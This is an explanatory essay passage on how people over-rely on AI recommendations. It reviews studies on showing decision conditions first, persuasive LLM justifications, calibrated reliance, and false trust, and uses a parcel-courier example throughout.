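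Some recommendations can't be verified in advance because they depend on chance. For example, a customer who needs a parcel within a week might accept a recommendation to use courier A despite a one-in-eight chance of a strike. If a strike makes the parcel late, then judged by the result, the customer accepted a wrong recommendation. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, and by that standard the customer was right to accept. This standard is fairer to the customer, but an experimenter who uses it has to know how well the person and the AI can each be expected to do.

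### Seeing the conditions before the advice

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes a mission-planning study in which some people saw the facts they needed to check the AI's advice before they saw the advice. Participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars along a proposed path. Everyone saw six charts of the path, showing, for example, heating, acceleration and confidence in the landing. Two-thirds also saw the conditions beforehand, including satellite positions and dust storms, and half of this group had to answer questions about those conditions. Everyone made an initial decision, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

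One of the two experiments had 90 participants and used an AI that was right 60% of the time. The AI failed in one kind of weather, which the researchers did not reveal. People who knew more about the conditions agreed with wrong recommendations less often (p < 0.001), with agreement falling towards 40%, and tended to agree with right ones more often. These changes partly cancelled out, and total agreement did not differ significantly (p = 0.08), so a study that measured only total agreement would have missed the benefit.

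The additional information had a cost, because people who saw the conditions reported more effort and mental demand. Frustration did not change significantly.

The people who relied most on wrong advice saw six charts projecting how the landing would go, but no information about the weather that made the AI fail. They were like a customer who reads "2 days" without knowing about the strike. However, Srivastava and colleagues also told the people who saw the weather conditions whether the AI considered those conditions safe, and that assessment was always right. Some of the benefit may have come from the assessment rather than from seeing the conditions.

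### Persuasion by concrete forecasts

Projected outcomes may also make over-reliance worse. "Your parcel should arrive in 2 days" sounds more like a fact than "0.18 points for speed", though both come from the same system. If the system's delivery estimate is wrong, the projected outcome repeats the error in a more convincing form.

Recent experiments with language models show that this worry is reasonable, although they tested written justifications, not forecasts in days or dollars. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either incomes or whether students would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, an older model. Three-quarters also saw its justifications, which were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

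The justifications made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), but they led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive texts also seemed to make people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately misleading explanations could be more persuasive than accurate ones.

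*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of a justification depended on the task. In one study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three steps. They got 37% right alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, even though it did not make them more accurate.

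Two further studies compared groups of 20 people. In both, the AI was right 60% of the time. "Recovery" means rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one.

| Task and display | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI's answer and a language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, AI's answer and probabilities for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
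| Logic questions, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions, AI's answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions, AI's answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |

For the visual puzzles, the differences in recovery among the displays were not quite significant (p = 0.055). For the logic questions, people who saw the language model's explanations got 72.5% right, significantly more than any other group and more than the AI alone. The difference in recovery is less certain. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one set may be a copying error.

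The tasks may differ because readers can verify a logical argument by comparing each step with the question. But they could do the same with an expert's explanation, which helped much less. Fok and Weld also classed explanations in an earlier experiment on logic questions as not allowing verification. Whether people can verify an answer seems to depend on how the explanation is written as well as on the task.

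Including drawbacks may make a justification less misleading. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures "false trust", the share of the answers people judge correct that are wrong. This differs from over-reliance, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept. In the example with 100 parcels, the false trust rate is 25% for the customer who accepts everything and 14% for the one who checks.

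The study, which had 25 people per group, found that people judged more answers to be correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave both the strengths and weaknesses of an answer. For the courier, such an explanation might be that A is faster but costs $40 more and will be late if the depot is closed.

### Comparing forecasts with other evidence

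People can check even a persuasive forecast against something outside the system, such as news of the strike, but only if they know something relevant and make the comparison. In the income task, many of those who wrongly followed the AI said they had little idea of the answer. People also may not look at the evidence they are offered. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes earlier studies of AI-assisted search in which explanations with links to sources helped reduce over-reliance, although few people inspected the sources.

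Customers can also compare a forecast with what happens, which is too late for the current parcel but can help with the next one. If the system gives each parcel a one-in-eight chance of delay, one late delivery proves little. But if three of the next four parcels are late, the customer has good reason to distrust the system. If the forecast were right and deliveries were independent, the chance of at least three delays in four would be less than 1%.

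But feedback doesn't always make people more skeptical. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and the justifications still increased reliance on wrong predictions. That feedback covered the participants' answers, not specific claims in the justifications. A delivery date tests the forecast more directly, but only for the courier the customer chose. A customer who always follows the system's advice to use courier A will learn how often A is late, but not whether the forecasts for B were any more accurate.
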